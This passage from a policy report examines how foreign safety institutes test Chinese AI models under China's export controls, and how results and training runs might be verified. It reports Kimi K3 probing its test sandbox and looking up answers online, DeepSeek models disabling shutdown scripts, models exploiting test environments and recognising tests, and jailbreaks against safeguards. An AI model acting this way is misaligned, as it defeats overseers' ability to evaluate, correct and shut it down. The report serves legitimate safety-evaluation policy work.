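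Other open releases continued. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The duty to register already covered new open releases, so Moonshot had to register the model if it met any of the draft's thresholds. Whether Moonshot did so before the release is not publicly known. The October reports name only DeepSeek and MiniMax, and the announcement does not provide for a public list of registrations.

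### Will China close its open models?

MOFCOM justifies the AI controls mainly on safety grounds. It argues that criminals or other non-state groups could use autonomous malicious code to attack power grids, defence systems or government networks, and that export controls help keep AI under human control. It included the automatic licences because it also wants to encourage open source. The ministry describes the revision as routine and says the other major economies have their own export controls.

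Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also give an economic reason for the controls. They say that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports its own, so it needs to keep core technologies from leaking out. They expect companies to keep exporting restricted technologies under licence.

The draft differs from the US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 less than Yuyuan Tantian suggests. The US framework, which Washington dropped in May 2025, would have controlled advanced chips and some model weights according to destination. The Chinese draft applies the same technical criteria to every country, apart from easier terms for members of the new organisation. But like the draft, the US framework used a threshold of 10^26 operations and did not control published weights. China's ordinary licences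 also let officials treat destinations differently.

The same commentary argues that open weights allow researchers and governments everywhere to test a leading model and reproduce its faults, because checking a model's safety doesn't require the tens of thousands of chips needed to train it. A foreign safety institute could use this argument almost word for word. The commentary also praises the controls for helping officials identify and stop transfers that threaten national security, including transfers of sensitive technology disguised as business cooperation. Beijing could view a private transfer of weights to a foreign government's institute as either safety testing or a security threat, depending on how far it trusted that government.

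Foreign analysts disagree about how long the open releases will last. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicted two weeks before the draft that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided whether to restrict them. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness but also for security and control, and Webster warns against focusing only on the call for openness. Webster is certain the government could stop the releases, and concludes from its inaction that officials did not consider the risks of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 unacceptable.

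The draft fits Webster's reading better than Fedasiuk's, at least for now, because it lets open releases continue while giving the government a way to stop them. Catherine Thorbecke came to much the same view in a Straits Times column of 23 October, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of models, though it is not doing so now. MOFCOM would not need a new law to cut off the supply. It could withdraw the automatic licence for the largest models and leave developers to apply for an ordinary one.

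China still has strong reasons not to restrict open models. Webster notes that they put Chinese technology into products around the world and attract investors and talent to the companies that make them. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, adds that developers abroad improve the models at no cost to China, which partly makes up for its shortage of advanced chips. Trivium China (2026) expected in July that Beijing would use this advantage for as long as possible, but saw signs that it might also tighten control over the distribution of weights.

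Much of the Chinese industry welcomed the draft. An analyst at a large brokerage told Cailianshe that the registrations had made it clearer how general-purpose open models could go abroad, and that some foreign customers had been holding back because they were unsure of the rules. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses said that small companies had been cautious because they had to guess what the law allowed. Yuyuan Tantian reported that companies were now more concerned with whether clearer practical guidance would follow. The analyst and the founder were both talking about selling or publishing models, and a clear procedure for that does little to help an institute obtain an unpublished one.

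Companies outside China have begun to plan for reduced access to Chinese models. Gradient Flow advises businesses that depend on a Chinese open model to have a backup supplier, because future releases may be delayed, limited to some countries or issued without weights. A safety institute cannot switch to another model in this way, because it cannot learn about one developer's model by testing another's.

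The releases of October and November are weak evidence of what the final rules will allow, because developers then only had to register and the ministries were still collecting or considering comments. The first application for an automatic licence for a large model under the final catalogue will be better evidence.

Webster thinks it entirely possible that models' growing offensive cyber abilities will eventually lead Beijing to hold weights back. Fear of domestic dissidents is, in Webster's view, a much less likely cause, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. If Webster is right, the first models to stay closed would be those with the strongest hacking abilities, which are also the models foreign institutes have the most reason to examine. To test them, the institutes would need either hosted access, if the developer offered it, or an ordinary licence, for which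 they would apply with the developer.

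## How have foreign institutes tested Chinese models so far?

As far as is publicly known, foreign safety institutes have tested Chinese models without an export licence and without special access from the developers. They used weights that anyone could download, or a model that the developer already offered to the public. The table lists the main evaluations that CAISI and UK AISI have published.

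| Model | Released | Results published | Tester | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | September 2025 | CAISI | Weights already public |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | CAISI | Weights already public |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | CAISI | Downloaded weights on CAISI's own servers |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | June and April 2026 | July 2026 | UK AISI | Public weights, on servers that the developers did not run |
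| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Probably hosted access |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October 2026 | 8 December 2026 | UK AISI | Hosted access through an API |

### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's first published evaluation of Chinese models covered three from DeepSeek, and CAISI used the scores as a baseline for its next evaluation. When it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found the model the most capable from any Chinese developer, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, the two models tied at 40 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 73.5 per cent. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web software, Kimi scored 50.5 per cent, DeepSeek V3.1 36.7 and GPT-5 65.6. Kimi did better in mathematics, where it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two tests.

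CAISI also measured censorship by checking how often a model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi's answers matched about 26 per cent of them when it was asked in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Censorship has little to do with dangerous abilities, and a Chinese developer might hesitate to invite a tester that publishes such figures.

### GLM-5.2 on foreign servers

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model that both institutes publicly examined. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release.

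For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent nothing to Z.ai's API. To check that it had set the model up correctly, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks.

Running the model this way keeps the test questions secret from the developer and ensures that the model doesn't change during testing. But it doesn't test the service that most customers use. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on safeguards, presumably because a developer can add filters on its own servers.

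CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. Its safeguards were uneven. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers added a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did. No publicly known attack hijacked it through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents.

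CAISI had the model's weights but left its refusal training in place. Anyone with the weights can remove that training with a technique called abliteration, so CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models, whose weights stay private, by four to seven months in hacking ability. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI relies less on the ranges because it has fewer of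 them, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan.

Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers tried again. A full attempt at one range would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 with the Claude models of similar ability.

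UK AISI thinks its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because its staff did not make the special effort a serious attacker would make to get the best performance from them.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates, so the testers could not have downloaded the model.

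The institutes do not state how they accessed K3. By far the most likely route is hosted access through the API of Moonshot or a partner. UK AISI had said it would put K3 through its standard tests once the weights were public, which suggests it did not already have them. According to the joint assessment, the model's "hosting setup" limited the institutes to a selection of tests. They could have run the rest with a private copy on their own machines.

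They don't explain the limit further. One possible reason is secrecy, since whoever runs a hosted model can read the questions, and an institute may not want to send unpublished tests to a Chinese company. Slow responses or usage caps could also explain the limit.

The first of the two main tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score depends on how many of 16 stages the exploit reaches, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

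K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 24.4 per cent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, whereas the US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes did not name the US models, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison, as Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The US models were probably among the strongest at the time, because the best US score in CAISI's report two weeks earlier was 57.2 per cent.

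The second test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had finished it in six or seven out of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's reliability precisely. With one success, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They add that the test range has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an attack route that its designers built in deliberately.

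The institutes tested the US models with system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, switched off, but tested K3 with whatever safeguards it had. This difference probably put K3 at little disadvantage, because its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

Underestimation is a bigger concern. UK AISI's remark about slightly underestimating open-weight models referred to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the joint assessment includes no such estimate for K3. But the testers had fewer ways to bring out K3's full capabilities, since they ran fewer tests and probably could not retrain it. They also calculated K3's overall hacking score from ExploitBench alone, so they give it a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

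This is the only evaluation in the table that appeared before Moonshot published the weights, so only it could have influenced that decision. Moonshot had published them by early August, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

### Did Kimi K3 escape from a British test?

Frontier Security, an American company, ran the tests behind early August headlines suggesting that K3 had broken out of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times. UK AISI supplied only the software.

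*Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026), a Chinese account, describes how Frontier ran K3 in the default sandbox of Inspect, UK AISI's free testing tool. The sandbox is meant to cut a model off from the outside world. K3 did not attack anyone, but it examined the network settings, found that it could reach some websites and looked up the answers to its test on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

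UK AISI told the magazine Wired that Frontier's account was inaccurate and irresponsible. It said that users have to configure Inspect for their own purposes and that it publishes guidance on how to do so. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings. Both statements can be true if the defaults do not suit a hacking test. Frontier also acknowledged that K3 had exploited a misconfiguration, not an unknown software flaw, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*.

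Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that the episode showed that K3 lacks guardrails other advanced models have. This is doubtful, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had left their own test environments in the preceding weeks, and some had then hacked outside organisations. The joint assessment is better evidence about K3's guardrails, because its testers directly asked for attacks and K3 complied.

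### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the trimmed hacking skills

Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Outsiders could test this claim through Moonshot's apps and API from 24 October, with the weights to follow by 4 November. An API is enough for many tests, and UK AISI used one, so Maier (2026) went too far in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter commentary, by objecting that nobody outside the company could check its benchmark figures until the weights were released.

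UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than earlier ones. Faisal (2026) gives the scores in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. On a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. When the attack had to begin from outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts, at a cost of about $42, and Mythos 5 never did, though their average performance was similar. Neither model solved the hardest range, which has no known way in, in 12 attempts each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every run they completed.

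Mythos 5 was about four and a half months older than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches the delay UK AISI estimated in July. The institute cannot rule out modest differences between the two models because there were so few attempts. It again stresses that nobody was defending the networks.

Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers needed no jailbreak. This is consistent with Moonshot's claim to have reduced the model's hacking skills, because the reduction concerned writing working exploits, which UK AISI did not test in this evaluation. Both models had a standard set of hacking tools, and a model that is worse at writing new exploits can still be good at attacking a network with existing tools.

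Now that the weights are public, a tester could also measure how easily someone could train the missing skills back in. For the safety of a downloadable model, this matters more than the score at launch, and testers cannot measure it through an ordinary API.

### What American developers provide

The same institutes get access to some American models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. In May 2026, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The checkpoint completed one cyber range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete another, Cooling Tower.

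American developers do not normally hand over their weights, however. CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its GLM-5.2 report through cloud APIs, while it had a complete copy of the Chinese model. Foreign testers can therefore do things to GLM-5.2 that they cannot do to GPT-5.5, such as retraining it without asking anyone. What they lack with Chinese models is early access and the developer's cooperation. No foreign institute has reported receiving any of the following from a Chinese developer:

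- a model that was not yet available to the public;
- a version from which the developer had removed the safeguards;
- a private copy of the weights, or checkpoints from the training run;
- training data, or a confidential description of it;
- training logs or source code;
- a visit to a data centre where the developer trains its models.

The second item matters least at present, because the Chinese models refuse few requests and testers can strip the safeguards from public weights themselves. Early access matters most, because a developer can remove a dangerous ability or withhold the weights only if it learns of the ability before publication.

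The dispute over how Moonshot trained K3 shows what training records could add to testing. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means using that model's outputs as training data. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly on exploits, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions and the copied outputs would include few answers to them. Testers cannot confirm this plausible theory from K3's answers alone, but they probably could with the training data and logs, which Western developers rarely share either.

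### Did Chinese law limit any of these tests?

Nothing in the published evaluations suggests that Chinese law hindered the tests. The developers of GLM-5.2 and the earlier models had already exported the weights by publishing them, and the institutes downloaded them as anyone else could. The joint test of K3 was limited, but the institutes attributed this to the hosting and mentioned no legal obstacle. The test also took place three months before China introduced the duty to register exports of large models. UK AISI tested K3.1 Pro through an API, and MOFCOM does not regard API access as a technology export. Any duty to register the weights fell on Moonshot.

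The law may have had more influence on tests that never took place. A developer that wanted to give UK AISI its chat logs, or CAISI a private copy of its weights, would have faced the procedures described in earlier sections, and some may have decided against it because of them. This is a guess, since there is no public record of a Chinese developer refusing an institute's request. But the export rules do not explain why no foreign institute has reported testing a Chinese model before its release, because a developer could give an institute API access a few weeks early without sending any weights abroad.

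If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, CAISI could not repeat its GLM-5.2 assessment in the same form. UK AISI's July comparison would also be hard to repeat, because it relied on servers independent of the developers, and their operators would probably need licensed weights under the October draft. The tests of K3 and K3.1 Pro could continue as long as the developers sold access abroad and did not block the institutes' accounts.

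Without model weights, the institutes could still produce most of the scores in this section, since exploit tasks, cyber ranges and questions about politics require only the model's answers. But they would lose their independence from the developer, which could read their questions, change the model between tests or give a more cautious version to an account it recognised. They also could not retrain a model or examine its internal workings. AISI notes that some of its safety research depends on having weights.

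Closed weights would have one advantage for safety, which is that the developer could still restrict the model after testers found a problem. When UK AISI found that K3.1 Pro would attack a company network without refusing, the weights had been public for about a month and Moonshot could no longer recall them. If Moonshot had only hosted the model, it could have added a filter the same day.

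## Could tests be run inside China and only the results shared abroad?

A developer could have its model tested in China and send only the findings abroad. A foreign safety institute would agree on the tests with a partner in China, the partner would run them, and the institute would receive a report with the scores. The weights, training data and logs would stay in China, so the developer would not need a technology-export licence or a security assessment for them. However, the institute would have to rely on tests it did not run.

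No foreign institute is publicly known to have an arrangement in which a Chinese partner runs tests in China and shares only the results. The closest example is a private one from November 2026, when DeepSeek paid a Chinese firm to test its leading model and the firm published the results.

### How Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek hired Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, to examine the version of V4 Pro released on 13 August. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The testers had black-box access through an API and ran the model with and without guardrails, the filters a provider adds around a model. They compared it with the April version of V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

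The testers ran standard benchmarks and tried to break the model's safeguards. They also checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data, and searched the logs for signs that the model had recognised a test or found a shortcut to the answer. An institute that received only a score could not search the logs itself.

V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biology benchmarks and might help someone work out why a laboratory procedure had failed.

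The model was much safer than the April version, but its safeguards were weak against a determined attacker. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails, which people who download the weights do not get, improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

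The result that attracted most attention came from a shutdown test described in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026). The model worked on a task in an environment with a script that would shut it down when the task was done. It disabled the script in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. In 80 per cent of the runs without guardrails, the model showed signs of knowing that it was being tested, so the 40 per cent figure is a poor guide to its behaviour in normal use.

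As Faisal points out, the public summary gives these rates without the number of cases or the prompts. If the 40 per cent came from 10 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent, whereas with 500 cases the range would be about 36 to 44 per cent. An agreement to share only results would therefore have to specify how much detail comes with each score.

### Was the assessment independent?

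Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. It agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the findings. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had agreed not to review, change or block the findings.

These terms prevent a developer from editing a report it dislikes, but DeepSeek still chose the tester, and a consultancy that wants more commissions has some reason to be lenient. DeepSeek and the consultancy also share ideas about what counts as dangerous. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a risk policy DeepSeek published a week later refers to "red lines" from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution. This is not improper, but a foreign institute would want a second opinion from someone outside the group.

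The unflattering findings make the assessment more credible, and testers whom DeepSeek did not pay have found similar weaknesses. Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, ran 34 evaluations of the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. The model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun used the public API and received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. Stan notes that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle. The models and tests differ too much for these results to confirm Concordia AI's numbers, but the results make it less likely that the commission distorted its overall findings.

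Concordia AI published its assessment 15 weeks after the model's release, even though DeepSeek cooperated with the testing, whereas Fangcun's results came out 11 days after the release of V4.1 Flash. Earlier testing is possible, since Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun, test its Hy4 model before its release in November.

Outside results may soon have more influence on what DeepSeek publishes. Under the new policy, every model card (the description that accompanies a release) must summarise the evaluation results, including external ones, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The company will also compare the risk of each new model with that of existing ones:

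- If the risk is lower than that of the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish the weights.
- If it reaches that level but not that of the leading closed models, DeepSeek must test the model without guardrails and get approval from its ethics committee.
- If it matches or exceeds the leading closed models, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis finds a safety margin, which it records internally.

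Based on Concordia AI's findings, V4 Pro would probably fall in the lowest category. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee is made up of DeepSeek managers and team members and invites outside experts when necessary. Outsiders can therefore supply evidence, but company staff decide what to do with it, and a foreign institute would see only DeepSeek's summary of its reasons.

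### Possible partners in China

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the obvious first contact, because it presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. However, it does not appear to be set up to test models, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). It was launched in February 2025 as a coalition of existing institutions, mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its leaders credibly claim official support, though its exact relationship with the government is unclear. CnAISDA could help negotiate a testing method and find someone to apply it, but it has no known power to make a developer cooperate or to approve the export of results.

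Several of its members do test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has evaluated AI systems since 2018. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey from October 2024, describes CAICT's Fangsheng platform, which checks a model's answers for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". Fangsheng also tests for "appeals for rights" by the AI, which may reflect a concern about loss of control. A foreign institute would find a single safety score from such a platform hard to use, because the score could combine measures of dangerous abilities and political obedience. The institute would need separate scores for the dangers both sides care about.

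Shanghai AI Laboratory is a better technical match. Its SALAD-Bench tests whether a model will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons or manipulate people, and its OpenCompass platform is widely used. But the laboratory's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry, which includes the companies it would be judging. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality and nature of the Chinese institutions' evaluations are sometimes unclear.

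Private testers such as Concordia AI have fewer ties to the state, and foreign regulators already know some of them. The European AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a 2026 workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. However, a private firm depends on the developer's goodwill and would struggle to insist on deeper access than an API provides.

### Joint tests without China

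Foreign institutes already have a way to compare their methods, but China has not been part of it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. It still had the same members in December 2025, when it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

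Its first joint test used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and covered general knowledge, multilingual ability and the model's tendency to invent facts when summarising text. The second tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, and a third, in 2025, covered AI agents. The tests were meant to show why institutes get different scores from the same model. Small choices, such as the wording of a prompt or the number of attempts, can change a result considerably.

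The same method would work with a Chinese partner. CAICT and UK AISI could both test a Chinese model whose weights are already public and compare their scores, without moving any technology across the border. If the scores agreed, UK AISI would have better reason to trust CAICT's figures for a model that it could not test itself. Agreement would show that CAICT is competent, but would not guarantee that it would report an embarrassing result about an unreleased model.

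### Which results may leave China?

A score is much easier to send abroad than a model, but Chinese law restricts some of the evidence behind it. The clearest restriction is in the rules on security flaws in network products, in force since September 2021, which cover both hardware and software. Article 9 forbids giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's provider. (The ban appears in an article about publishing flaws, so a lawyer could argue that it does not cover a confidential report, but a cautious tester would not rely on that.)

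Suppose a tester in Shanghai asks a model to attack 20 home routers and the model finds new flaws in three. The tester can tell UK AISI that the model succeeded on three of the 20, but can't explain how until the flaws are public. If the model finds a flaw in Chrome, the tester may report it to Google but not to UK AISI. Institutes can largely avoid this problem by testing models on flaws that are already public, as ExploitBench does, but that would exclude the most realistic test, which is whether a model can find unknown flaws.

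Testers can also find flaws by accident. Concordia AI noticed that V4 Pro sometimes tried to exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the task. If such a weakness were in Inspect, UK AISI's own testing software, UK AISI could receive the details as the provider.

It is less clear whether the rules cover jailbreaks. A hidden instruction that makes a chatbot leak a user's emails looks like an ordinary security flaw, but a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a poison doesn't break into anything, so it fits the definition less well. A tester could avoid the question by reporting how often jailbreaks worked and leaving out the prompts.

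The rules also give Chinese officials early knowledge of flaws, because a provider must report any flaw in its own product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had reported a critical flaw in the Log4j software to the American foundation that maintains it without promptly telling the ministry.

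Officials could also classify findings about dangerous abilities as important data, perhaps under the term "test data" in Beijing's negative list. Concordia AI published its findings on biology and hacking in English, with no sign of official objection, but those findings were about a model that was already public and weaker than its rivals. Officials would have a stronger reason to hold back a finding that an unreleased model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

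| What the partner sends | What the institute can judge | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Roughly how capable or safe the model is | Low |
| Scores for each task, with the number of attempts | How reliable the result is | Low for a public model; higher if an unreleased one has dangerous abilities |
| Full records of the tests | How the model behaved and whether it recognised the test | Possible important data; personal information in some answers |
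| Details of new software flaws | Whether the model really found them | Forbidden, except to the product's provider |

### Is the tested model the one that people use?

Even an honest report is of little value if the developer supplies a safer model for the test than it later releases. For an open-weight model, a cryptographic fingerprint offers a good check. The fingerprint, also called a hash, is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The check would work as follows:

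1. The partner calculates the fingerprint of the weights on the machine that will run the tests.
2. It sends the fingerprint abroad before testing begins.
3. After the release, the institute downloads the weights and calculates their fingerprint.
4. If the two strings match, the files are identical.

The partner needs the model's weights to calculate the fingerprint, so a tester with only API access, as Concordia AI had, cannot do it. Developers often publish a model in several formats, each with its own fingerprint, and would have to list them all. A matching fingerprint does not prove that the partner ran the tests on that file. A foreign observer could watch the partner calculate the fingerprint and start the tests, but would need some technical control over the machine to rule out a switch to a different file.

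Once the weights are public, the institute can also repeat some of the tests. A partner that expects this has a strong reason to report honestly, so results-only testing is most credible for a model that the developer plans to publish soon. The testing is most useful if it happens early enough to change the developer's decision to publish.

Users of a model that stays on the developer's servers never see the model file, so they have nothing to compare with the fingerprint. The institute can still repeat tests through the public service. If the partner reported that a model resisted shutdown in 12 per cent of cases, and the institute saw it do so in 20 of 50 new runs, the chance of a result at least that high would be about one in two million if the rate had not changed. The institute would know that something was different, but not whether the developer had swapped the model, weakened a filter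 or changed the model's hidden instructions. Fifty runs would also be too few to detect a small change.

Some AI chips can sign a statement of what software they are running, which could link a fingerprint to a live service. But both governments would have to trust the chip's maker, and the United States would be unlikely to trust Huawei, while China would be unlikely to trust Nvidia.

### Who sees the test questions?

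Foreign institutes have their own reasons not to send tests to China. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them, and a good score would then mean little. Questions about pathogens or hacking may also reveal dangerous information, and the institute might need an export licence from its own government to share them.

Instead, the partner could write its own questions to an agreed specification. An institute would send the partner a description of the skills to test, the number of questions and the scoring rules, and keep its own questions secret. The two sets would differ in difficulty, but testing the same public models with both would show by how much.

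Where the institute does share questions, it can keep some back until the model is available to the public. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests why this is worthwhile. In DeepSeek's technical report, the model was competitive with leading US models on a range of benchmarks. It did worse on some of the tests CAISI added, including PortBench, a private software-engineering test. This does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, because developers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their models do best. An agreement can prevent such selection by fixing the list of tests in advance, as CAISI did, and requiring the partner to report every score.

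Keeping the questions secret does not help if the model can tell that it is being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a finding by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, that models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu went within a few months from almost never noticing they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as US models. Tests in London or Washington have the same problem, but there the institute can read the model's reasoning and discount a suspicious result. If the test were run in China, the institute would need the test records as well as the score to do this, and the records are harder to get out of the country.

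## Could foreign inspectors check a training run in China?

Testing a finished model reveals little about how much computation went into making it, so if China and other countries agreed to cap the size of training runs, inspectors would need evidence from inside the data centre. China has no such agreement with anyone, and Chinese law has no procedure for such inspections. A developer that let foreign inspectors in today would have to handle each request under existing laws on data, trade, infrastructure and secrecy, and could lawfully meet only some of them without state approval.

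Researchers usually use a cap on computation as their example. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe. It uses computation as a substitute because AI safety science is not yet mature enough to settle such arguments.

### What inspectors would have to confirm

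*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early and detailed system for checking training runs. Each AI chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, so that the developer could not swap in false weights beforehand. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, including its settings, its training data in order and a series of checkpoints. Governments would track chips from the factory to their owners. When inspectors found a fingerprint on a chip, the developer would have to produce the transcript of the run that created it, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check that the transcript was genuine.

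Later studies added other sources of evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' task into four questions:

- Did the declared run happen as the developer described it?
- Did it comply with the agreed rule?
- Did the known data centres carry out any other large run?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre?

The last two are necessary because a developer could report one run honestly and break the limit in another building.

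### Counting the chips

Inspectors need to examine only some of the chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and spreads a secret run of 10^26 FLOP over a year. A fingerprint is incriminating only if the run had already passed the inspectors' threshold when the chip saved it, so Shavit's method is guaranteed to catch a run only if it reaches twice the threshold. To catch this run, the inspectors would therefore set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

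The second half of the run would occupy the equivalent of about 1,590 chips for the whole year, or 1.6 per cent of the total. With one fingerprint every ten days on average and monthly inspections, a randomly chosen chip would have a 1.5 per cent chance of holding incriminating evidence. The chance of catching the company after inspecting *n* chips is then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 0.015)^n

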